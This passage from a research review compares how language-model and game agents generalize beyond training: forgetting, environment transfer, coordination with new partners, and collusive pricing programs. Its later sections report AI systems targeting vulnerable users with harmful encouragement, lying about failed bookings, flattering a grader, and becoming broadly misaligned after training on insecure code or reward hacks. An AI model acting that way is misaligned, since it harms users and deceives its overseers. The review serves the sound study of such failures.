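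The choice of algorithm still matters because reinforcement learning generates its own training data. It produces many answers that the model was already likely to give, and GRPO gives most weight to problems of suitable difficulty. A developer who uses SFT has to find such examples elsewhere, and Lin, Hou and their colleagues got their best results with examples from models trained with reinforcement learning. Developers usually have a fixed set of answers from a person or a different model, and in that situation reinforcement learning is more likely than SFT to preserve old skills.

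On-policy distillation combines parts of reinforcement learning and imitation. The model being trained writes its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but learns from a teacher's predictions instead of a reward, so it needs a capable teacher. Hou and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce forgetting more efficiently than reinforcement learning does.

The controlled experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and most trained them on mathematics, puzzles or other tasks with answers that a program can check. No experiment kept the prompts, the written reasoning, the number of answers and the source of the answers all the same for both methods, so the effect of the algorithm alone remains uncertain.

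## Language-model agents tested in environments they were not trained in

Most of the comparisons between imitation and reinforcement learning used questions that a model answers in a single response. An agent that shops, searches the web or moves through a text world takes many actions and reads the result of each before choosing the next.

When a language-model agent enters a new environment, its observations, its available actions and the knowledge it needs can all change at once. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent reads long lists of products and prices, can search and click, and needs some knowledge of clothes sizes. In ALFWorld, a household described in text, it reads which objects are in a room, types commands such as "open fridge", and needs to make good guesses about where people keep their knives. Because its actions are text, the agent can try new commands, but it can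 also type ones that the environment does not accept.

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox where they could change the user's request, the tools, the observations and the subject area. Agents trained with supervised fine-tuning and those trained with reinforcement learning both performed worse under these changes, to varying degrees.

### Large gains at home, small gains elsewhere

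In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), Xi, Guo and colleagues used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world described in text).

Xi and colleagues first tested transfer within a single environment, dividing its tasks into easy and hard by how well the 7B model did on them before training. Training on easy shopping tasks raised that model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, while training on the hard tasks gave 81.4. The hard tasks used the same two commands and the same kinds of page, so the agent could reuse much of what it had learned. The gain was smaller in SearchQA, where training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones from 10.4 to 21.1.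 They report that training on easy tasks first and hard ones second usually works best, but this order gave the highest overall score in only five of their ten combinations of model and environment.

The agents then attempted environments they had not trained in. The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100. WebShop and BabyAI use graded rewards, so their scores are not success rates.

| Training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
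|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

Training on shopping tasks raised the score on those tasks by 57.9 points and scores in the other environments by an average of 4.8. Across all five training environments, the average gain in environments a model had not been trained in was 3.4 points for the 7B model and 3.3 for the 3B model. About 60% of the 7B model's total gain in untrained environments came from BabyAI, where its score rose after training in any of the other four. The average gain across the remaining 16 pairs of training and test environments was 1.7 points.

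The largest transfer, 18.5 points, was from SearchQA to WebShop, both of which involve searching. In an example that Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got irrelevant products. The model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right item. Transfer to ALFWorld was harder. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so an agent cannot tell whether it used the wrong words or tried something impossible.

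Training in BabyAI cut the 7B model's shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list and struggled to produce valid actions without it. That is plausible, but the 3B model also trained with the list, and its shopping score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Testing the explanation would require training in BabyAI with the list hidden.

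### Learning several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in another, for all 20 ordered pairs. They found little forgetting, with the score in the first environment falling by an average of 2 points. A model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 86.3 in WebShop, compared with 86.5 before the second stage. Scores fell further for some pairs, including TextCraft followed by SearchQA, where the TextCraft score fell from 80.9 to 71.6.

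Training in one environment first did not usually help the model in the second. In 15 of the 20 pairs, it scored lower in the second environment than a model trained only there. The average drop over all 20 pairs was 2.3 points. The largest was in BabyAI after training in ALFWorld, where the model scored 75.6 instead of 88.8. The order of training also affected scores in environments outside the pair. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a score of 40.6 on TextCraft, while the reverse order gave 25.0.

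Training a policy in all five environments one after another gave results comparable to mixing their tasks from the start, though the policy forgot some of what it had learned in ALFWorld and SearchQA. This shows that one policy can hold several sets of skills. The experiment does not measure transfer to a new environment, because the policy was trained in all five.

Some tasks require an agent to use several familiar environments together. *CrossEnv* (2026) tested models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on combinations of environments that never occurred together in training, and all three models improved. Training on workflows of up to 14 tool calls also helped the two larger models with workflows of 24 to 28 calls, but the smallest model got worse at longer tasks late in training.

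### Which training environments do least damage

Developers often do not know where users will deploy an agent, so they need to know which training environments best preserve its other skills. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* by training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment at a time and testing it in the others. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, where the agent carries out simulated laboratory experiments.

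Liu and colleagues propose that two properties of the training environment matter:

- **State information richness** is how much information the agent has to process before it acts. They measure it by the average number of characters in a state.
- **Planning complexity** is how hard it is to put together a long sequence of actions that reaches the goal. They measure it by the average length of a starting model's attempts, counting every failure as 50 steps. If the model solves a quarter of the tasks in 20 steps each and fails the rest, the value is 42.5.

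The table shows these measures and the results for one of their two starting models, which had already undergone some SFT. The last two columns show changes in success rate, in percentage points.

| Training | Characters per state | Average length | Change at home | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
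| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Success fell in all 12 tests outside the training environment, so a better training environment here is one that causes a smaller drop. SciWorld and Sokoban are high or fairly high on both measures. WebShop pages contain a lot of text, but the agent mostly has to check products one by one. ALFWorld tasks take more steps, but their descriptions are short.

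Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle on a six-by-six grid, reduced the model's success rate on SciWorld tasks from 18.0% to 13.0%. Training on ALFWorld instead reduced it to 10.0%, even though ALFWorld is a more realistic household environment and much more similar to SciWorld. Liu and colleagues explain the difference by saying that Sokoban makes the agent extract the relevant facts from a long description and plan ahead, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out.

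The model had also learned more in ALFWorld than in Sokoban, and more learning might cause more forgetting. To check this, the team doubled the Sokoban training, which increased the gain in Sokoban to 68.4 points. The average loss in other environments grew to 4.7 points, still less than after ALFWorld training. But the success rate in SciWorld fell to 9.7%, so Sokoban training no longer had an advantage there.

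Four environments are too few to separate the effects of two properties from those of the environments' other differences, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive. The measures are also crude. Much of a Sokoban state is a list of wall coordinates. The average length depends largely on how often the starting model failed, because it failed most tasks in both Sokoban and ALFWorld.

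### Adding irrelevant text

A better test changes one property and keeps the task the same. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training attempts, without changing the goals, actions or rewards. This method is similar to domain randomisation for robots. In ALFWorld they inserted sentences about extra objects, such as a greasy mug near the sink. In WebShop they added advertisements and unsuitable products, and in Sokoban they described rubble and sealed doors outside the reachable area.

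The extra text improved 11 of the 15 results in other environments, and total success outside the training environment rose by 6% to 33% across all six comparisons. The clearest case was an agent trained in WebShop, which started with 21.9% success in ALFWorld. Training with ordinary pages lowered this to 17.0%, while training with the extra text raised it to 25.8%. The extra text had little effect on learning in the training environment, but too much of it made the tasks hard to learn, so the team had to adjust the amount.

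This is stronger evidence than the comparison of four environments, because the researchers changed the text themselves. It shows that practice at ignoring distractions can help an agent elsewhere, as training with pasted rectangles did in CoinRun. SciWorld and Sokoban may have done less damage for a different reason, since their long descriptions contain facts the agent needs.

### Warm-up and written reasoning

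Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld at first, so Liu and colleagues made two starting models. They gave the first 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. They gave the second a short period of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which they compare to mid-training. Most of the fine-tuning examples were expert demonstrations from SciWorld, and the rest were the first model's attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop.

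The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) warm-up protected skills in the environments its examples covered. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, success in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0% for the model without the warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% for the model with it. The warm-up had the opposite effect in Sokoban, which its examples did not include. After training in WebShop, success in Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.0% for the model with the warm-up and barely changed for the model without it (12.5% to 12.8%). A developer who uses such a warm-up for an agent whose future tasks are unknown therefore needs a broad mixture of examples.

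The team also trained and tested agents that acted without first writing out their reasoning. In ALFWorld, the first model succeeded in 77.0% of tasks without reasoning and 73.0% with it. But after ALFWorld training, its success rate in WebShop was 0.8% without reasoning and 15.2% with it. For the second model, the WebShop rates were 1.0% and 30.5%. Linking familiar observations directly to actions may work in the training environment but fail in a new one. However, agents trained in WebShop did better at Sokoban without reasoning. Liu and colleagues also give no scores from before training for agents without reasoning, so part of the difference may have already existed.

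### Why one study finds gains and the other losses

Both studies trained agents in ALFWorld and tested them in WebShop. Xi and colleagues' 7B model improved from 28.6 to 34.3, while Liu and colleagues' first model fell from 34.4% to 15.2%. The choice of environments therefore cannot fully explain why the results differ.

Xi and colleagues started with general instruction-following models, which may have gained from practice at acting over many turns, but Liu and colleagues' first model had just learned to use WebShop, so later training could erase that skill. This does not explain every loss, because the same model also got worse at ALFWorld, which its warm-up had not included, after more WebShop training.

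The other tests also differed. Xi and colleagues included BabyAI, where scores rose after almost any training, while Liu and colleagues included SciWorld, where their model needed expert demonstrations to get started. The models came from different families, Qwen and Llama. Liu and colleagues listed the available actions in the prompts for all four environments, while Xi and colleagues did so only in BabyAI. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. In both studies, however, agents gained far more in their training environment than elsewhere, and a high score there was weak evidence of whether other skills had improved or declined.

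### Larger models and office work

Studies of larger models report more consistent gains, although they also changed the training tasks. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026) trained GLM 4.6 with GRPO in a simulated customer-support company with 23 tools. GLM 4.6 has 355 billion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time, according to *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026). After training, its success rate on new tasks in the same company rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its scores on three outside tests of tool use rose by between 4.5 and 7.4 points.

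In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks. A typical task took 30 to 40 turns and might combine a browser, a spreadsheet and a calendar. Success on 40 similar tasks rose by 17.5 points, from 10.0% to 27.5%. Gains on five outside benchmarks ranged from 2.8 to 9.6 points and averaged 5.4. Two of these benchmarks test software work, which the training tasks did not include. Success on one of them, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

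Mehta and colleagues also looked for habits that might explain the transfer. On SWE-Bench Pro, the trained model ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5% before training, and looked up the same information less often. In an office task about a website experiment, the original model inverted the ratio of clicks to page views and reported conversion rates above 100%, while the trained model first worked out the order of events. Checking work and reading data carefully are useful in both office tasks and software work, so these habits may be what carried over.

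This evidence comes from a single training run. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and the experiment did not separate the effects of the two stages. Some training tools also came from Toolathlon, the outside benchmark on which the model improved most. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which builds training environments, including CORECRAFT.

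*CORECRAFT* attributes its transfer partly to realism, whereas Liu and colleagues found that realism mattered little. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) supports Liu and colleagues for search tasks. Its agents searched articles about fictional worlds that a program generated from fixed rules, and they improved at real search tasks even though the worlds shared no facts with reality. Transfer depended more on the number of facts an agent had to link together than on other kinds of complexity, which also fits the idea that planning matters.

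Developers can also vary the environments or change the training goal. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained an agent on tasks from about 1,000 synthetic environments and reports gains of 7.8 and 9.8 points on two outside benchmarks. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning raised scores in unfamiliar tool environments by only about one point. Changing the environments along with the agent produced gains 2.2 to 4.3 times as large. *State2State* (2026) found that ordinary training on ScienceWorld (SciWorld) helped little in ALFWorld. Training the agent to reach states discovered by exploration transferred better, and random exploration found more useful states than a strong language model did.

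### Predicting what an environment will do

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model to predict an environment's response to an action. The model takes a command and the history so far, then predicts what the computer would display. A second model compares the prediction with the real response and scores it on qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency.

In one experiment, the team applied reinforcement learning only to predictions of a computer terminal. Prediction scores in three other environments rose as well.

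| Environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal (trained) | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Other software tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

This experiment tested only the model's predictions, so the model never had to choose a command or complete a task. The gains in the other environments appeared within the first ten training steps, so some of them may come from learning how to present a prediction rather than from new knowledge of how environments work. The scoring model may also have introduced errors. During development, the team found a model adding praise for its own output to raise its reward, and changed the scoring to prevent this.

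A separate experiment tested how well a model acted after reinforcement learning on prediction alone. The model, which had 35 billion parameters, improved on seven agent benchmarks with no further training. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%, and its score on a function-calling benchmark outside the prediction data rose from 62.3 to 71.3. When the model predicted a result before acting on Terminal-Bench, it was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. Better prediction may therefore have helped it choose actions, but the team did not compare this training with an equal amount of some other reinforcement learning.

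The team also used a trained predictor as a simulated search engine for fictional worlds. An agent that practised there improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on a real search benchmark, while one trained with a live search engine reached 45.6. The simulated results left out details by design, so the first agent learned to open more pages, and its average rose from 2.5 to 4.0 per attempt. The live results often contained the answer, and the second agent's average fell to 1.5.

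## Experiments with new partners, rivals and users

When a task involves other people or programs, their behaviour is part of the context. A partner who always walks clockwise round a kitchen changes the results of an agent's actions, much as a slippery floor does. Unlike a floor, a partner can also learn, and an agent and partner that learn together can come to rely on habits that no other partner shares.

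### Why agents trained with copies of themselves fail with strangers

Self-play, in which one policy controls all the players during training, has produced superhuman agents for chess, Go and poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why that success does not extend to cooperation. In a competitive game, the agent prepares for its opponent's strongest reply, so a weaker reply only raises its score. In their example, an opponent's mistake gives the agent 7 points instead of the 3 it expected. In the cooperative version, the agent expects 8 points from a joint plan but gets only 1 when its partner makes the mistake.

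Cooperating agents may also settle on arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they earn 1 point, except for one lever that is worth only 0.9. If an agent becomes slightly more likely by chance to choose one of the 1-point levers early in self-play, that lever produces a match more often, so training makes the agent even more likely to choose it. Eventually the agent always chooses that lever and earns 1 point with its copy.

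Another training run will probably settle on a different lever. Two agents from different runs choose the same lever only about one time in nine, so their average reward is 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one both players can single out.

### Other-Play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, trains an agent with copies of itself that make these arbitrary choices differently. The designer supplies a set Φ of symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the states and actions that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. Self-play maximises J(π, π), the expected return of a policy with an identical copy. Other-Play maximises

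average of J(π, φ(π)) over all φ in Φ

where φ(π) is the same policy with its labels changed by φ. A policy that picks a 1-point lever matches its relabelled copy one time in nine, while a policy that picks the 0.9 lever always matches. Other-Play therefore learns to pick the 0.9 lever.

The team's main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other hints about colours and numbers, and earn up to 25 points by playing cards in order. Self-play agents attach private meanings to these hints. One agent used a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an independently trained agent took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The five colours are interchangeable under the rules, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player during training, which stops conventions tied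 to one colour from working.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network's design. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict whether a card was playable, which encouraged them to act on what the hints literally revealed.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
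| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

These differences do not show up in an agent's score with a copy of itself. The team also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so success with similar agents did not predict success with people.

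Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on the listed symmetries. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours does not disrupt that. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) therefore uses a wider class of relabellings, which preserve the expected return of the best self-play policies. Applying them to trained agents improved coordination in every group tested. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues instead encourage agents to focus on the same conspicuous objects. This gives unfamiliar partners a shared signal, and it improved their coordination.

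### Human partners in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested cooperation with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it for 20 points. For each of five kitchens, the team recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people. They trained one imitation model on half of the recordings and another on the rest. A reinforcement learning agent trained with the first model as its partner and was then tested with the second, which stood in for a person.

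The team compared the agent that had practised with the human model with one trained by self-play and one from a group of three agents that learned together. The self-play and group-trained agents did very well with their usual partners but much worse with the stand-in. The first agent did considerably better with the stand-in than they did.

Sixty people recruited online then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play (p = 0.01) and group training (p < 0.01) was statistically significant. But the researchers had excluded games in which people mostly tested or obstructed the agent. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

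The agents' habits help explain the results. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if its partner would move in a particular direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. Carroll and colleagues suspect the differences were smaller with real people because they learned to work around these habits, which the imitation model could not do.

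### Practising with varied partners

Training with several agents does not help much if they all learn the same conventions. This may be why group training failed in Overcooked. Hu and colleagues also had no success with it in Hanabi. Fictitious Co-Play instead trains a pool of agents separately, then trains a new agent to cooperate with all of them.

If half of the partners in the pool move clockwise round the ring-shaped kitchen and half move anticlockwise, an agent that always goes clockwise will collide with half of them. An agent that watches which way its partner is going can work with all of them, so training rewards paying attention to the partner. If every partner went the same way, paying attention would bring no extra reward.

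The pool of training partners still has to cover the ways people play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Every agent in the pool learned to make onion soup, so the final agent ruined the plans of a person who wanted to make tomato soup. Adding more agents with the same reward would not have helped, because they would also have learned to make onion soup.

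*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method that searches for conventions that differ from one another. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only method whose average score with people exceeded 3.25, the average for people playing with an expert human partner. The self-play convention suited only half of the situations in which the right action depended on the partner's convention.

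Carroll and colleagues had suggested that training one agent in many kitchens might force it to learn more general habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both partners and environments, and reports better coordination than earlier methods in tests that included 73 human players. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that a varied pool of partners is often not enough. They block some states in virtual copies of the game, which exposes the agent to a wide range of imperfect partners, and they report strong results with people. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) address partners who are sometimes out of view. Their agent uses past interactions to estimate where the partner is and how it tends to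 behave.

Some methods prepare several strategies in advance. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) groups practice partners by behaviour and matches a policy to each group. During a game, the agent infers which group its new partner resembles and uses that group's policy. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) also infers its partner's type during play. It adapted to new people whose strategies resembled those in training. Both approaches depend on how well the known types describe a new partner.

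### Pricing agents that meet a new rival

Sellers can also coordinate, at their customers' expense, by keeping prices high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would do this in a simulated market, with 1,000 runs for each setting. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how profitable each price is likely to be after each recent set of prices. After every round, a program updates one entry:

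new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to collude, but they learned to charge prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Substantial collusion also appeared with three or four sellers. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, all against the same rivals.

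Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested such programs against unfamiliar rivals. Two sellers each chose from 20 prices after seeing both prices from the previous round. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the most profitable joint price about 1.92. The study measures collusion with an index:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

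The index is 0 for competitive profits and 1 for monopoly profits. If both sellers charge 1.70, it is about 0.71.

Eschenbaum and colleagues trained 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels, and the average index at the end of training ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. They then froze the policies and matched programs from different pairs. When costs were unchanged, the index fell to about zero, and further rounds did not raise it. When the new rival's costs differed from those in training, the index averaged 72% lower than in training.

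Each pair of programs had learned its own conventions. A policy specifies a price for each of 400 combinations of previous prices, and pairs that charged the same high price often punished price cuts in different ways. When programs from two such pairs competed, their responses did not lead back to the high price.

Collusion largely recovered if the programs kept learning with their new rivals, but this took a long time. The original training had needed more than 2 million rounds on average. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) argues that in many industries the losses from so much experimentation would bankrupt a firm or get its managers fired. Training in a simulator avoids those losses, but the program then faces a real rival it has not trained with.

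High prices did carry over when each program's only input was its own previous price. This restriction cut the number of situations from 400 to 20, and a policy could no longer be fitted to a particular rival's moves. The index was then almost the same with new rivals as in training, although it was high only at some cost levels, mainly the higher ones. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their pricing programs.

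It is less clear that these programs were colluding in the sense used by Calvano and colleagues, which requires punishment for price cuts. A program that cannot observe its rival's price cannot respond to a cut. The high prices may have lasted only because the frozen policies never learned to undercut each other. The programs did worse when they continued to learn, which is consistent with this explanation.

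Evidence from real markets is unsettled. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions real cases of high prices linked to algorithms but finds no consensus on whether algorithmic collusion exists. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adds that firms' programs may not learn by random trial and error the way simulated ones do.

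### Chatbots trained on user feedback

A chatbot's users also differ in what they reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The team used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

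| Scenario | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | No mention of the error | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice about a risky activity | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

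At first, all simulated users rewarded these answers. In a second experiment with the therapy scenario, only some did, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the others appropriately. It could identify the vulnerable users from short profiles, which suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

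A simple calculation shows why the chatbot needs such a cue. If a harmful answer gains g points with a vulnerable user and loses l points with anyone else, it pays only when

P(user is vulnerable, given the conversation) > l / (g + l)

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the harmful answer is a good bet only when the probability of a gain is above 50%. Without a cue, that probability is 2%, so the harmful answer is a bad bet. A reliable cue can raise the probability above 50% for a few users.

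The cue that identifies vulnerable users can be arbitrary. In a further test, half the users were vulnerable, and the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users faster than when their profiles suggested gullibility. In another version, both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot had to infer the user's type from later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

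### One strategy for everyone or a strategy for each type

In the booking scenario, no user could see that a booking had failed, so the same lie could work on everyone. In the therapy scenario, only some users rated encouragement highly, so the chatbot learned to choose its strategy by user type. Training favours this when users reward different behaviour and the conversation reveals their type. Overcooked agents that identify a partner's type use the same ability to cooperate better.

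Tests are more likely to catch a strategy used on everyone, such as flattery in a released model, than one used only on a small group. If that group is 2% of users, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them. If the chatbot harms everyone in the group and nobody else, its average rate of harm is 2%. A standard test may also lack the cue that triggers the strategy. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxic language.

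Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy scenario. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could make a harmful model look safe.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This reduced harm in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour. In the therapy scenario it removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the borderline ones that remained still taught the chatbot to cause more serious harm.

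### What simulated users cannot show

The experiments show what a chatbot can learn from a given kind of feedback, but not how many real people would give such feedback. The researchers chose the share of vulnerable users and told a language model how to rate answers as those users. Another language model wrote the user profiles and was instructed to make one group seem gullible and the other independent. The resulting cues may be more consistent than those real users give.

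Some of the scenarios were also unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The booking tool always failed, and risky activities led to pleasant experiences. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the simulated users could not regret the advice a month later, warn others or stop using the chatbot. Real people might do any of these things, just as the human players in Overcooked adapted in ways the imitation model could not.

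Williams and colleagues reply that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of real users rewarded harmful answers. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned through RLHF to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. That study involved real people, but the stakes were lower and the models had no profiles to help them target individuals.

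## Experiments on narrow rewards that change conduct broadly

The therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to encourage harmful wishes in the users who rewarded this, but treated other users appropriately. In other experiments, training on one kind of bad behaviour had much wider effects, changing how a model acted in unrelated conversations.

Suppose a developer rewards a coding model for passing tests, and the model finds a way to pass them without solving the problem. It may have learned only to cheat on coding tests. It may have learned a wider habit of chasing scores, so that it also pads an essay if a grader rewards length. Or training may have changed its broader character as an assistant, so that it gives reckless advice to someone with chest pain. All three possibilities earn the same reward in training, just as seeking the coin and running to the right did in CoinRun.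 To tell them apart, researchers test the model on tasks increasingly different from the training task.

### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model also misbehaved on other subjects, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This effect is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

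Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. One model trained on wrong car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

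Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects led to broad misalignment, and training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. This may be partly because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the team counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. Human-written errors seem less dangerous. When the team trained GPT-4o on such errors in mathematics and code, less than 1% of its answers were misaligned as long as it remained coherent.

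Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or cars. Misalignment appeared in many of these areas. It was much stronger in a version without safety training, although safety training had made no meaningful difference with supervised fine-tuning. The team suspects that a model's initial behaviour matters more in on-policy training. This is plausible because a model without safety training probably produces more malicious answers for the reward to strengthen.

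The reinforcement learning result also rules out the explanation that models in the earlier SFT experiments learned bad conduct by copying a malicious style from their training data. The wrong answers in that data came from a model instructed to be wrong, so they might have contained traces of such a style. A reward is a single number and cannot convey that detail. The general pattern of bad conduct was therefore probably already in the pretrained model, and reward made it more frequent.

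### Cheating on tests

Developers would not normally reward bad advice on purpose, but they sometimes reward cheating by accident. Taylor and colleagues (2025) created *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset of answers that exploit the way a task is scored, mostly in low-stakes situations. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, repeated the experiment and found that fine-tuning on these answers caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on similar answers without the cheating did not.

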